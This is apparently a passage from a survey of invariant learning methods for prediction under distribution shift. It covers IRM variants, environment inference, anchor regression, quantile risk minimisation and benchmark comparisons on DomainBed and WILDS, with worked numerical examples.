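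In the earlier example, the unstable features u1 and u2 have class 1 means of (3, 1) in one environment and (1, 3) in the other. The difference between these means identifies only the direction u1 − u2, so the predictor can still use u1 + u2, as it can under IRM. Adding a third environment with means (1, 1) identifies the other direction. In general, this version still needs one more environment than there are unstable features.

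A second version compares each class's feature covariances across environments. If the variance of the unstable features changes, the difference between two covariance matrices can reveal all the unstable directions at once, so two environments are enough. This version avoids the earlier threshold by using information that IRM ignores, but it would not help in the example above, where every variance is 1.

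*Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (Lu and colleagues, 2021) deals with inputs that are nonlinear mixtures of hidden variables. Its method first recovers the hidden variables up to simple transformations, then uses independence tests to find the direct causes of Y among them, and trains a predictor on those causes. The method also assumes that the distribution of the hidden variables, given Y and the environment, belongs to an exponential family, a broad class that includes the normal distribution.

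Recovering the hidden variables also requires enough different combinations of target value and environment. For n hidden variables that are normally distributed and independent given the target and environment, theorems of this kind typically need 2n + 1 combinations, so two classes require at least n + 1 environments. The guarantee avoids the nonlinear failure that Rosenfeld and colleagues described, but it holds only with unlimited data and a correct model of the hidden variables.

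### Do the improvements hold up in a later comparison?

*Towards Understanding Variants of Invariant Risk Minimization through the Lens of Calibration* (Yoshida and Naganuma, 2024) compares ERM, IRMv1 and four of IRMv1's successors by how much their calibration error varies between environments. A classifier is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that, for example, 80% of its predictions made with 80% confidence are correct. Yoshida and Naganuma used this measure because, under IRM's condition, predictions made with the same confidence should be right equally often in every environment, even if the confidence is too high.

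On Colored MNIST, IRMv1 and the Bayesian, Pareto and information-bottleneck versions had similar calibration in training and test environments. IRM games and ERM were less consistent. The table gives the average variance of calibration error on three other image collections, whose environments differ in rotation, artistic style or source. Lower values are better.

| Method | Variance of calibration error |
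|---|---|
| IRM games | 9.2 |
| Information-bottleneck IRM | 9.4 |
| ERM | 13.4 |
| Pareto IRM | 17.0 |
| Bayesian IRM | 20.2 |
| IRMv1 | 31.1 |

The information-bottleneck version was the most consistent on two other measures of calibration, which is some independent evidence for its entropy penalty. The Bayesian and Pareto versions improved on IRMv1 but were less consistent than ERM. Comparing total calibration error is an imperfect test, because two environments can have the same total with mistakes at different confidence levels. The experiments also used only one test environment per collection.

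Yoshida and Naganuma stopped training early to give the methods similar test accuracy, so their experiments can't rank the methods by accuracy. They cite earlier comparisons to conclude that no practical approximation of IRM is generally more accurate than well-tuned ERM in new environments.

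## Where do the environments come from?

Somebody has to choose how to divide the data into environments before applying ICP or IRM. According to Bühlmann, in a good division the distribution of the inputs differs between environments but the mechanism that produces Y stays the same.

If we randomly split the data from one environment in half, both halves have the same distribution, so every relation looks invariant. The empty set then passes ICP's test, and ICP identifies no causes. The ERM predictor is optimal in both halves, so it meets IRM's constraint, and IRM returns the same predictor as ERM.

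Other divisions change too much, including how the label depends on its causes. *Robust Representation Learning through Explicit Environment Modeling* (2026) gives the example of medical images from several hospitals, each with its own imaging protocol. Dividing the images by hospital shows that the protocol is an unstable feature. But if the hospitals also had different standards for making a diagnosis, the environment would affect the label directly, and even the true causes would look unstable. The paper studies this case and aims for good average accuracy in new environments instead of invariance.

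### Splitting on a measured variable

An analyst with data from only one environment can try to create several by splitting the data on a variable U. Peters and colleagues show that ICP's coverage guarantee still holds if U is neither Y nor a direct or indirect effect of Y, for example because U comes before Y in time. Such a variable carries no further information about Y once Y's direct causes are known, so splitting on it leaves the distribution of Y given those causes unchanged.

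Splitting on an effect of Y breaks this rule. In environment A of the running example, X1 causes Y, Y causes X2, and every noise variance is 1. One analyst splits the data by whether X1 is above zero, and another by whether X2 is above zero. With unlimited data, ICP gives them these results:

| Set | Split on X1 | Split on X2 |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | rejected | rejected |
| {X1} | accepted | rejected |
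| {X2} | rejected | accepted |
| {X1, X2} | accepted | accepted |
| Output | {X1} | {X2} |

The split on X2 breaks the invariance of {X1}. When X1 = 0, Y averages zero overall, but it averages 0.56 in the half with positive X2 and −0.56 in the half with negative X2, because a high X2 suggests that the noise in Y was high. {X2} passes the invariance test, because cases with the same X2 always fall in the same half, so the split can't change how Y depends on X2.

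The second analyst therefore reports an effect of Y as a cause, and more data would not fix this. The earlier result that ICP returns only direct or indirect causes assumed that nothing influences the environment, but here Y does. The first analyst gets the right answer only by knowing in advance that Y does not influence X1.

Neither split helps IRM. When the split depends only on the inputs, the best prediction of Y from all the inputs is the same function in both halves. If the model is flexible enough to represent that function, the ERM predictor has no penalty.

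Time is often a safe variable to split on. Bühlmann suggests using blocks of consecutive observations as environments, or clustering the data on variables that Y does not affect. The guarantee limits the risk of selecting false causes under any such split, but Peters and colleagues do not settle how many of the true causes the method can identify with it.

### Pooling environments

Analysts can also merge environments. If the distribution of Y given its causes is the same in two environments, it is the same in their mixture, so ICP's guarantee still holds. Merging gives each test more data, but it can remove the differences ICP uses to identify the causes.

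Suppose we have 20 environments with 100 observations each, ten distributed like A and ten like B. If we merge the ten of each kind, we get two environments of 1,000 observations each, which is enough to reject {X2} about four times in five. If each merged environment instead contains five of each kind, the two have the same distribution and ICP returns the empty set.

The researchers in the yeast study pooled all the deletion strains because they had only one sample for each deleted gene. Peters and colleagues suggest deciding in advance how to pool, or trying several versions and correcting the significance level for the number tried.

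### Inferring environments from unlabelled data

The data often come with no usable record of their environments. *Why Invariance is Not Enough for Biomedical Domain Generalization* (2026) notes that clinical datasets often lack reliable or relevant metadata. Even when there is plenty of metadata, such as the scanner, department and hospital, it may be unclear which of these should define the environments.

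Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2020), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, propose a method (EIIL) that infers the environments from the mistakes of an ordinary model:

1. Train a reference model, usually with ERM, and then freeze it.
2. Give every training example a probability of belonging to the first of two environments. Adjust these probabilities by gradient steps to make the reference model's IRMv1 penalty as large as possible.
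3. Train a new model from scratch on the two inferred environments, using IRM or another method that needs environment labels.

On Colored MNIST, colour matches the label in 85% of the pooled training images, so the reference model relies mostly on colour. The split on which this model most violates invariance puts the images whose colour matches the label in one environment and the rest in the other. Colour then predicts the label correctly 100% of the time in the first environment and 0% in the second, a much larger gap than the original 80% and 90%. Shape still predicts the label correctly 75% of the time in both.

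The method reached 68.4% test accuracy without environment labels, compared with 65.5% for IRM with the original environments and 13.8% for ERM. Its lead over IRM is about as large as the reported variation between runs, but even matching IRM without the labels is a strong result.

Creager and colleagues also tested the method on Waterbirds, a set of pictures of land and water birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. Here they trained the final model with group DRO, which minimises the worst average loss among the groups. Accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background rose from 60.3% with ERM to 78.7%, compared with 84.6% for group DRO with the true groups. They describe the results as optimistic because they reused training settings that earlier researchers had tuned with some labelled validation data.

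### What if the reference model learned the stable feature?

The method depends on the reference model having learned the unstable feature. Creager and colleagues tested this by changing the label noise in Colored MNIST, which determines how well shape predicts the label:

| Label noise | Result |
|---|---|
| Above 20% | EIIL matches or beats IRM |
| 10% to 20% | EIIL is worse than IRM but better than ERM |
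| Below 10% | ERM does well and EIIL fails |

When there is little noise, shape predicts the label better than colour does, so the reference model learns shape. The inferred environments then separate the images whose shape matches the label from those whose shape does not, and the final model learns to ignore shape. With a reference model that used only colour, the method worked at every noise level.

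One suggestion is to choose the reference model using validation data that contain the kind of shift expected later. A model whose accuracy falls sharply on those data has probably learned an unstable relationship. But this requires data from a second environment, which the method was meant to make unnecessary.

Inferring environments from a reference model may fail even if that model uses only unstable features. Chen, Xiong and colleagues (2022), in *When Does Group Invariant Learning Survive Spurious Correlations?*, consider two unstable features that are independent of each other given the label. Suppose these are colour and a small patch in the corner of the image, and colour is the better predictor. The reference model predicts from colour whenever the two disagree, so the inferred environments differ in whether colour matches the label. The patch is equally reliable in both environments,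 so it looks invariant, and the final model uses it.

The inferred environments can also have different class proportions. Suppose half the pictures show cows and half show camels, with 90% of the cows on grass but only 60% of the camels on sand. Then 60% of the pictures with a typical background show cows, but only 20% of those with an unusual background do. An animal whose shape is hard to make out is more likely to be a cow in the first group than in the second, so the relationship between shape and label also appears to change between environments.

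Chen and colleagues' remedy still needs a reference model that captures the unstable features. The method groups examples with similar reference predictions and splits a group further if the predictions within it are still related to the label. It then weights the examples so that every group has the same class proportions.

They tested this on digits with both a colour and a patch, where a predictor that uses only shape can reach about 75% accuracy. With IRM as the final step and settings chosen on held-out training data, test accuracy was 62.5%, compared with 50.6% for both EIIL and ERM. Without the weights, it fell to 51.0%. We should expect this drop, because the groups then depend only on the inputs and, as with the splits on X1 and X2, ERM's solution has no penalty.

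### Two processes with the same pooled data

Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, prove that no method can solve the problem in general from inputs and labels alone. Their example has a label Y and two features, X1 and X2, which all take the values 0 and 1. Two different processes could have produced the data, each with two environments of equal size:

| | Process 1 | Process 2 |
|---|---|---|
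| Cause of Y | X1 | X2 |
| How often Y equals its cause | 75%, 75% | 85%, 85% |
| Unstable feature | X2 | X1 |
| How often the unstable feature equals Y | 80%, 90% | 80%, 70% |

In the pooled data from either process, X1 equals Y 75% of the time, X2 equals Y 85% of the time, and the two features are independent given Y. The pooled distributions are therefore identical. A method that uses only the pooled data must return the same predictor for both processes, and any feature it uses is unstable in one of them. With environment labels, IRM can distinguish the processes, because the feature whose agreement with Y varies across environments is different in each.

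Lin and colleagues extend this to any pooled distribution in which the unstable features are related to Y. There is always another process that produces the same distribution but has different invariant features, including some that were unstable in the original process.

The first process describes Colored MNIST, with X1 as shape and X2 as colour. Lin and colleagues built a second dataset, MCOLOR, from the other process, so that colour is stable and shape is not. The test accuracies were:

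| Method | Environment labels | Colored MNIST | MCOLOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| EIIL | No | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| IRM | Yes | 66.4% | 84.7% |
| ERM on the stable feature only | No | 72.1% | 85.0% |

EIIL succeeds on Colored MNIST because it treats the feature that ERM prefers as unstable. That assumption is true for Colored MNIST but false for MCOLOR, and one cannot tell from the pooled data which case applies.

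### What can an auxiliary variable restore?

Lin and colleagues' own method, ZIN, uses an auxiliary variable Z, such as the time or place of each example's collection. It learns a function that assigns examples to environments using only Z. The penalty is the total amount by which the loss would fall if each environment had its own final layer. ZIN chooses the assignment that maximises this penalty, while training the representation to keep both the penalty and the prediction error small.

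For this to identify the invariant features, Z has to meet two conditions:

- Once the invariant features are known, no division based on Z gives any further information about Y.
- For every unstable feature, some division based on Z changes its relation to Y.

The method drops some invariant features if the first condition fails, and keeps an unstable one if the second fails. The proof that the two conditions are sufficient covers selecting individual features and extends to linear representations, but not to neural networks in general. It also assumes that adding another feature to an unstable one never removes the penalty.

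The first condition rules out a Z that is an effect of Y, as ICP's rule does, and a Z that is a direct cause of Y missing from the inputs. The label itself doesn't qualify, nor does a free choice of environment for each example, as in EIIL. Such a choice could, for instance, sort the examples by label and make every feature look unstable. EIIL avoids this on Colored MNIST because the two classes are equally common and colour is equally reliable for both.

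In a simulation where the unstable feature became less reliable over time, ZIN used time as Z. Its accuracy in the worst test environment was 85.4%, compared with 85.5% for IRM with the true environments, 57.3% for ERM and 16.8% for EIIL.

The second condition mattered in a test on celebrity photographs. The task was to detect smiling, which was correlated with gender in the training data. With one auxiliary attribute (whether the person looked young), ZIN's worst-case accuracy was 47.6%, the same as ERM's. With seven attributes, including glasses and blond hair, it rose to 67.3%. IRM, which was given gender, reached 75.0%.

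A test on satellite data involved the first condition. ZIN classified land cover in an unseen region with 66.1% accuracy when Z was location and 62.5% when Z was climate, compared with 58.3% for ERM. The authors attribute the difference between the two ZIN results to climate being informative about land cover itself.

### Recent methods for inferring environments

Recent methods make different assumptions about which differences matter:

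- *A Unified Invariant Learning Framework for Graph Classification* (2025) first separates the features into stable and environmental ones, and then groups examples with K-means, a standard clustering algorithm. The environments can only be as good as that first separation.
- *Environment Inference for Learning Generalizable Dynamical System* (2025) assigns each recorded trajectory to an environment so as to minimise the total loss, even when the number of environments is unknown. EIIL instead looks for the division on which a fixed model does worst.
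- *Universal Adaptive Environment Discovery* (2025) assumes an invariant representation as motivation, but its statistical guarantees don't need one to exist. They therefore can't show that the method finds it.
- Wang, Lai and Zhong (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization for Total Variation Based Invariant Risk Minimization*, combine ZIN's learned division with the learned penalty strength described in the previous section.

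None of these gets around the impossibility result. Without a suitable auxiliary variable, each method has to assume something about which features are unstable.

### Is a set of environments diverse enough?

A simple first check is whether the inputs reveal which environment an example came from. *Rethinking Data Augmentation under Covariate Shift* (2026) measures how much information each input carries about the environment, and requires the most informative input to carry at least 0.05 nats. (A fair coin flip carries 0.69 nats.) A random split correctly fails this check. But environments made by clustering the inputs will usually pass whether or not they are useful, and the harmful split on X2 would pass too.

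When there are few enough variables to run ICP, the list of accepted sets is more informative because it shows which of Patel's two activation conditions fails. If ICP accepts incomplete sets of causes, the environments don't disturb the causes enough. If it accepts sets containing effects of Y, the environments leave the mechanisms of those effects unchanged. A small sample can also make ICP accept such sets, so it helps to check whether the list shrinks as the data grow.

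With the Bayesian method of Wu and colleagues, the corresponding sign is that the probability is split among several sets. If ICP rejects every set, more variety is unlikely to help, because the environments may be affecting Y directly or a hidden variable may be interfering.

When features are learned, a combination of unstable features may still look stable, as u1 + u2 did in the earlier example. Zhou and colleagues' rank condition rules this out. An analyst with candidate features can do a rough check by comparing their class averages across environments and counting the independent directions in which the averages differ. If the count is below the suspected number of unstable features, the averages alone can't reveal every unstable combination.

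Class proportions are also worth comparing across inferred environments. In Chen and colleagues' digit experiment, EIIL's two groups were almost perfectly balanced. In a collection of sentence pairs, the ratio of one class to the other was 2.87 in one group and 0.17 in the other. Weighting can correct such an imbalance, but when Chen and colleagues added weights to EIIL on the sentence pairs, its accuracy did not improve, because its groups still did not expose all the unstable features.

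## Is full invariance the right thing to ask for?

An invariant predictor ignores every input whose relation to the target might change, so it is less accurate than it could be whenever the relation doesn't change. In environment A of the running example, the causal predictor, which uses X1 alone, has an expected squared error of 1. The best predictor from both inputs, ½X1 + ½X2, has an error of ½, so requiring invariance doubles the error as long as X2's relation to the target stays the same.

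Suppose a new environment adds a constant d to X2. The error of ½X1 + ½X2 rises to ½ + d²/4, while the causal predictor's error stays at 1. The causal predictor is therefore more accurate once the shift exceeds √2, or about 1.4. This is a moderate change, since X2 has a standard deviation of about 1.7 in environment A. If the noise in X2 becomes more variable instead, its variance has to rise from 1 to more than 3 before the causal predictor is more accurate.

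For other noise variances, the break-even shift is √(t + v), the standard deviation of X2 among cases with the same X1. If t is 10 and v is 1, as in one environment of the original example, the causal predictor's error is 10, compared with 0.9 for the best predictor from both inputs. X2 has to shift by more than 3.3 before the causal predictor is better.

The choice also depends on how often shifts occur. With t = v = 1, a shift of 10 raises the error of ½X1 + ½X2 to 25.5. If 2% of future cases come from an environment with that shift and the rest come from A, the two predictors have the same average error.

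A predictor can also combine the two variables, with weight b on X2 and 1 − b on X1. Its error is then (1 − b)² + b²(1 + d²). If the shift can be at most D in either direction, setting b to 1/(2 + D²) minimises the worst-case error, which becomes (1 + D²)/(2 + D²). This is below the causal predictor's error of 1 for every finite D, so the causal predictor never has the smallest worst-case error when this kind of shift has a known limit.

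Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) likewise warn in *DISCERN* that suppressing variation between groups of patients can also remove information about the disease.

### Anchor regression

In *Anchor regression*, Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018) propose a method that makes this kind of compromise using the differences between environments in the training data. An anchor is a variable, such as the hospital or the date, that may influence the inputs, the target or hidden variables, but that none of them influences. The analyst needs the anchor only for training.

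When the anchor is a label for the environment, let r be the residual Y − β·X and let r̄_e be its mean in environment e. All variables are centred, so their overall means are zero. Anchor regression chooses the coefficients β that minimise

average of (r − r̄_e)² + γ · average of r̄_e²

The first term measures errors within environments, and the second measures how much the average error differs between them. For other anchors, such as a continuous one, the best linear prediction of r from the anchors takes the place of r̄_e. The parameter γ sets the weight of the second term, and three of its values give familiar methods:

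- With γ = 0, the method subtracts each environment's mean from the inputs and the target and then runs an ordinary regression. Statisticians call this partialling out the anchors.
- With γ = 1, the two terms add up to the usual mean squared error, so the method is ordinary least squares.
- As γ grows without limit, the method approaches the instrumental-variable solution, which makes the mean residual in every environment as close to zero as possible.

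The last solution gives the causal coefficients if the anchors affect Y only through the inputs, are unrelated to any hidden confounders, and shift the inputs in enough different ways. Anchor regression requires none of these conditions. For example, an anchor can act directly on Y, which would break ICP's guarantee. The coefficients then lose their causal meaning, but the method still has a guarantee about prediction.

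### What does the penalty protect against?

The guarantee assumes that all the structural equations are linear and that the anchors act by adding shifts to the variables. Let M be the matrix of the anchors' effects, A the list of anchors, and v the list of shifts in a new environment. For any coefficients β, Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove that the anchor regression objective equals the largest expected squared error over all shifts satisfying

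vvᵀ ⪯ γ · M E[AAᵀ] Mᵀ

The symbol ⪯ means that the right side minus the left is positive semidefinite, so the condition limits the shift in every direction. With a single anchor, it allows shifts in the same direction as those in the training data, up to √γ times their root-mean-square size.

The proof uses the fact that, in a linear model, the residual is a combination of noise terms plus a combination w·v of the shifts. The noise contributes the same amount in every environment, and that amount is the first term of the objective. In training, the average square of the shifts' contribution is wᵀM E[AAᵀ]Mᵀw, which is the second term without its factor γ. The largest value of (w·v)² over the allowed shifts is γ times this average.

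This numerical case uses the running example with noise variances of 1. Half the training data comes from an environment that raises X2 by 1, and half from one that lowers it by 1. With weights of 1 − b on X1 and b on X2, the mean residual is −b in the first environment and b in the second. The objective is then (1 − b)² + b² + γb², and the best b is 1/(2 + γ). The last four columns of the table give the expected squared error when a new environment shifts X2 by the amount shown.

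| γ | Weights on X1, X2 | No shift | Shift of 1 | Shift of √5 | Shift of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2, 1/2 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.75 | 25.5 |
| 1 | 2/3, 1/3 | 0.56 | 0.67 | 1.11 | 11.7 |
| 5 | 6/7, 1/7 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 2.8 |
| No limit | 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Each finite γ gives the lowest error for a shift of size √γ, as the theorem implies. The causal predictor has lower error than the γ = 5 predictor only when the shift exceeds about 3.5.

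Anchor regression is also easy to compute. For each environment, the analyst multiplies the means of the inputs and the target by √γ and leaves the deviations from those means unchanged:

X̃ = (X − X̄_e) + √γ·X̄_e and Ỹ = (Y − Ȳ_e) + √γ·Ȳ_e

Ordinary least squares on the transformed data then gives the anchor regression coefficients. With γ = 5 in the example, the transformation increases the shifts of 1 in X2 to about 2.24, so the regression is fitted to data with exaggerated differences between environments. With more inputs than observations, the analyst can use the lasso on the transformed data. The usual confidence intervals from regression on the transformed data are not valid.

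### Shifts that anchor regression misses

Anchor regression with environment labels responds only to differences in means. In environments A, B and C of the running example, every variable has a mean of zero, so the second term is zero for all coefficients. The method therefore returns the pooled ERM solution for every positive γ, although ICP can identify X1 from the changes in variance. The theorem does not cover shifts in directions absent from the training data.

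A predictor that is invariant to changes in the inputs can still lose accuracy when a hidden variable shifts. In the earlier example with a hidden variable H, X is H plus noise, Y is X + H plus noise, and H and both noise terms have variance 1. If a new environment shifts H by d, the causal coefficient of 1 has an expected squared error of 2 + d². The ordinary regression coefficient, 3/2, has an error of 1.5 + d²/4, which is lower for every d. A coefficient of 2 keeps the error constant because it accounts for both the effect of X on Y and the effect of H. If an anchor shifted H during training, anchor regression would move towards this coefficient as γ grew. Rothenhäusler and colleagues give a similar example, in which the causal coefficient does worse than ordinary regression at every size of shift.

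### Choosing γ

An analyst who knows how large future shifts may be, relative to those in training, can set γ directly. When the inputs, target and a single anchor are jointly normal, the objective equals a quantile of the expected squared error across values of the anchor, and γ determines which quantile. For example, γ = 3.84 gives the 95% quantile.

For other data, Rothenhäusler and colleagues recommend cross-validation that never splits an environment between the training and test parts. They tried anchor regression on 17,379 hourly counts of bicycle rentals in Washington, with four weather measurements as inputs and the day as the anchor. A γ of about 2 gave the lowest 90% quantile of the daily error, about 10% below that of ordinary least squares. They picked that γ using the test data, so the figure is somewhat optimistic.

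### Intensive-care data from nine databases

The largest application so far is by Londschien, Burger and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression*. They used records of about 400,000 patients from nine intensive-care databases in the United States, Europe and China. There were four prediction tasks:

- the level of creatinine in the blood 24 hours ahead
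- the level of lactate four hours ahead
- acute kidney injury within 48 hours
- circulatory failure within eight hours

The researchers used the database as the anchor. They tested a model on each of six core databases after training it on the other five. They used the remaining three databases only for testing, because they expected these to differ most. One covers a Chinese children's hospital, another covers Chinese patients with suspected infections, and the third comes from Chicago-area hospitals and has sparser records.

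The study tested linear anchor regression and a new version, anchor boosting, which sums the predictions of many small decision trees fitted to the same kind of objective. The worst-case theorem does not cover anchor boosting.

For creatinine, anchor boosting reduced the mean squared error by around 1% on four databases and around 3% on the children's hospital data. The linear version reduced it by 1% to 3% on three databases, including the children's hospital. For kidney injury, anchor boosting improved a standard measure of accuracy for rare events by about 1% on some databases and about 4% on the children's hospital data. Some other combinations of task and database showed no gain.

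A small percentage improvement can still equal the benefit of many more local patients. Londschien and colleagues also asked how many local patients a model trained only on the target database would need to match the anchor model. For creatinine, a good choice of γ roughly doubled that number for one database with boosting and for three with the linear method. The largest percentage gain was on the children's hospital, but fewer than 100 local patients were enough to match either anchor model there, so the gain had little practical value for any hospital that could collect even a small sample.

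These gains also depend on choosing γ well. Leaving out one core database at a time usually selected a γ between 1 and 4, which was too small for the three most dissimilar databases. In the linear models, a tenfold increase in the ordinary penalty on large coefficients lowered the best γ about tenfold, so γ doesn't simply measure the size of the expected shift.

The results fit the theory only loosely. The theory assumes that databases differ by shifts, with the same amount of noise in each, but the errors varied between databases far more than anchor regression changed them. The method even helped when the anchors were diagnosis codes, which are influenced by the patient's condition because doctors usually assign them at the end of a stay. Londschien and colleagues take this as a sign of robustness, but it also makes the gains weak evidence for the causal explanation of why the method works.

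### Minimising a quantile of the risk

Eastwood, Robey and colleagues (2022), in *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization*, treat environments as random draws from a distribution, so each predictor has a distribution of risks. They minimise the α-quantile of those risks, which is the level that the risk stays below with probability α. Raising α from 0.5 to 1 shifts the aim from a typical environment to the worst case.

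Suppose that only the variance v of the noise in X2 changes in the running example, and that v is at most 4 in 90% of environments. The predictor that minimises the 90% quantile of the error across environments puts a weight of 1/5 on X2. Its error is at most 0.8 in those environments, compared with 1 for the causal predictor, but it rises to 4.64 in a rare environment with v = 100.

The algorithm measures the risk in each training environment and fits a smooth curve to these values. The curve extends beyond the largest risk seen, so as α approaches 1 the algorithm favours predictors with equal risks. Eastwood and colleagues prove that this recovers the causal coefficients in a linear model under certain conditions. One condition is that the causal predictor has the same risk in every environment. As with V-REx, this condition fails if the noise in Y changes between environments.

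They tested the method on wildlife photographs, with 243 cameras for training and 48 for testing. Lower risks are better.

| Method | Average risk | 90% quantile | Worst camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 1.31 | 2.73 | 5.25 |
| IRM | 1.53 | 2.36 | 7.46 |
| Quantile method, α = 0.90 | 0.98 | 1.81 | 4.48 |
| Quantile method, α = 0.99 | 0.99 | 2.00 | 3.55 |

The lower average risk is surprising because the method is not designed to reduce it. Eastwood and colleagues suggest that the 48 test cameras may be unrepresentative. On a second task, predicting molecular properties, ERM had a slightly lower average risk, but the quantile method with α = 0.99 cut the worst risk from 16.0 to 7.2.

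α is a true probability only if the future environments come from the same distribution as the training environments, which Eastwood and colleagues admit is rarely the case. They suggest, for example, choosing 100 American hospitals at random, training on their data, and then using the model in all American hospitals. With only two or three training environments, an estimate of the 90% quantile depends mostly on the shape of the fitted curve.

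### Choosing the most accurate invariant set

ICP keeps only the inputs that appear in every accepted set, which suits a search for causes but can discard inputs that help prediction. Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues (2015), in *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning*, run similar tests on every subset but keep the accepted set with the lowest error on held-out data. If all the environments are identical, for example, ICP returns the empty set, while their method uses all the inputs.

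The aim is close to that of the stable blanket, and in the running example the method selects the same sets: {X1, X2} with environments A and B, and {X1} once C is added.

This rule depends more on accurate tests than ICP does. If the tests wrongly accept a set, that set becomes the final answer when it predicts best, and sets with unstable features often predict best in the training environments.

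### When nobody can bound the shift

All these compromises require us to judge from past environments how far future ones may differ. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues prove that a predictor based on an invariant set has the smallest worst-case error if the only restriction on new environments is that Y keeps the same distribution given that set.

In the running example, the causal predictor's error is 1 in every environment allowed, and no other predictor has a better worst case. An adversary could make X2 useless by replacing it with random noise unrelated to X1 and Y, and then no predictor could have an error below 1.

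The adversary can raise the error without using extreme values of X2. If the new X2 has the same mean and variance as in environment A, the error of ½X1 + ½X2 rises from ½ to 2. Checking that each input stays within its usual range would not reveal the change.

Full invariance is therefore most attractive when someone may deliberately manipulate the inputs, or when new equipment or policies could change them in ways the training data don't include. In the running example, it adds ½ to the error, while the loss from relying on X2 has no upper limit. But the added error can be much larger, as it was with t = 10, so an analyst must compare it with the harm that a large error would cause.

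Invariance can also reduce average error. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues consider an effect of Y whose coefficient varies randomly between environments around a mean of zero. Using this effect to predict Y in a new environment is as likely to hurt as to help, so giving it any weight increases the average error. If the mean is not zero, the invariant predictor is guaranteed to have lower average error only when the coefficient varies enough. Both results assume that the chosen set of variables stays invariant in the new environment.

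## Do predictors trained for invariance do better on real data?

On Colored MNIST, IRM can remove a shortcut that researchers built into the data. In 2020, two groups tested IRM on more realistic data, and both found that it rarely helped.

### DomainBed

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed, a test bed that runs ERM, IRM and seven other methods under identical conditions. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had also co-written the original IRM paper, so they had no obvious reason to want IRM to do badly.

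DomainBed contains seven image collections, each divided into environments. Colored MNIST and Rotated MNIST, which shows digits at different angles, are artificial, and the other five contain ordinary pictures. In PACS, for example, the environments are photographs, art, cartoons and sketches. The researchers hid one environment at a time, trained on the rest, and measured accuracy on the hidden one. For each method and hidden environment, they tried 20 random combinations of settings, such as the learning rate and λ. They ran the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

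With settings chosen on held-out training images, ERM averaged 67.0% accuracy across the seven collections and IRM averaged 66.0%. Most of the difference came from DomainNet, where ERM reached 41.2% and IRM 35.7%. Without DomainNet and Colored MNIST, the averages were almost equal, at 75.2% for ERM and 75.0% for IRM. No other method beat ERM's average by more than one point, however the settings were chosen.

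ERM also beat the best published results by 0.8 to 2.0 points on the four collections where Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared them. They suspect this was due to a larger network, stronger image augmentation (random crops, flips and colour changes during training), careful tuning and, for the rotated digits, more training data. Some of the gains earlier papers reported for new methods may therefore have come from comparing them with a weak version of ERM.

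### Choosing settings without the test environment

DomainBed compared three rules for choosing among the 20 combinations of settings:

- Held-out training images: keep the model with the highest accuracy on images set aside from the training environments.
- Leave one environment out: train on all but one of the training environments, measure accuracy on the one left out, and repeat for each. Then retrain on all of them with the settings that did best on average.
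- Test environment: keep the model with the highest accuracy on labelled images from the hidden environment.

| Rule | ERM, all seven | IRM, all seven | ERM, Colored MNIST | IRM, Colored MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out training images | 67.0% | 66.0% | 52.0% | 51.8% |
| Leave one environment out | 63.8% | 62.9% | 34.2% | 36.3% |
| Test environment | 68.9% | 69.2% | 58.5% | 70.2% |

On Colored MNIST, the choice of selection rule changes IRM's accuracy by up to 34 points. A search of only 20 settings found good IRM models, but the first two rules did not select them. IRM's small lead in the last row comes entirely from Colored MNIST. On the other six collections, ERM led by 1.8 points even when both methods could use the test environment to choose their settings.

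The first two rules fail on Colored MNIST when the hidden environment is the reversed one, where colour usually indicates the wrong label. Colour predicts the training labels better than shape does, so both rules favour models that rely on colour. Leaving one environment out also leaves only one to train on, so IRM has no second environment to compare it with.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz reject the test-environment rule as a way to compare methods. When they used it, they limited each method to one check per combination of settings and did not let it stop training early. They argue that choosing settings always requires an assumption about how the test data relate to the training data, so a method is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings.

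A compromise is to choose settings on a separate validation environment that differs from both the training and test environments, but this helps only if the shortcut also fails there. An analyst who has such an environment could train on it instead. If we train on equal amounts of data from each of Colored MNIST's two training environments and the reversed environment, colour is right only 60% of the time overall. Shape is then the better guide, and ERM should follow it whenever the two disagree.

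### WILDS

In *WILDS*, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) assembled ten data sets with shifts that occur in practice, such as new hospitals, cameras or countries. They tested IRM on nine of them, leaving out the one that involves locating wheat heads in photographs because IRM does not carry over easily to that kind of task. On all nine, a higher score is better.

| Data set and task | Environments | ERM | IRM |
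|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam, animal species | 323 cameras | 31.0 | 15.1 |
| Camelyon17, tumours | 5 hospitals | 70.3 | 64.2 |
| RxRx1, genetic changes in cells | 51 experimental batches | 29.9 | 8.2 |
| OGB-MolPCBA, molecular properties | 120,084 molecular scaffolds | 27.2 | 15.6 |
| CivilComments, toxic comments | 16 demographic groups | 56.0 | 66.3 |
| FMoW, land use | 16 years in 5 regions | 32.3 | 30.0 |
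| PovertyMap, household wealth | 23 countries, urban and rural | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| Amazon, review sentiment | 2,586 reviewers | 53.8 | 52.4 |
| Py150, code completion | 8,421 code repositories | 67.9 | 64.3 |

IRM scored lower than ERM on eight of the nine data sets, and on three of them its score was roughly half of ERM's or less. Some of the other differences, including those on Camelyon17 and PovertyMap, are small compared with the variation between runs. The researchers attribute IRM's one gain, on CivilComments, to their implementation, which showed the model extra examples from small demographic groups, so the gain is not evidence for invariance.

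On RxRx1, ERM reached 39.8% when its training data included images from the test batches, compared with 29.9% when the training data did not. Harder test data therefore don't fully explain the low scores, and there was room for an improvement that IRM did not achieve.

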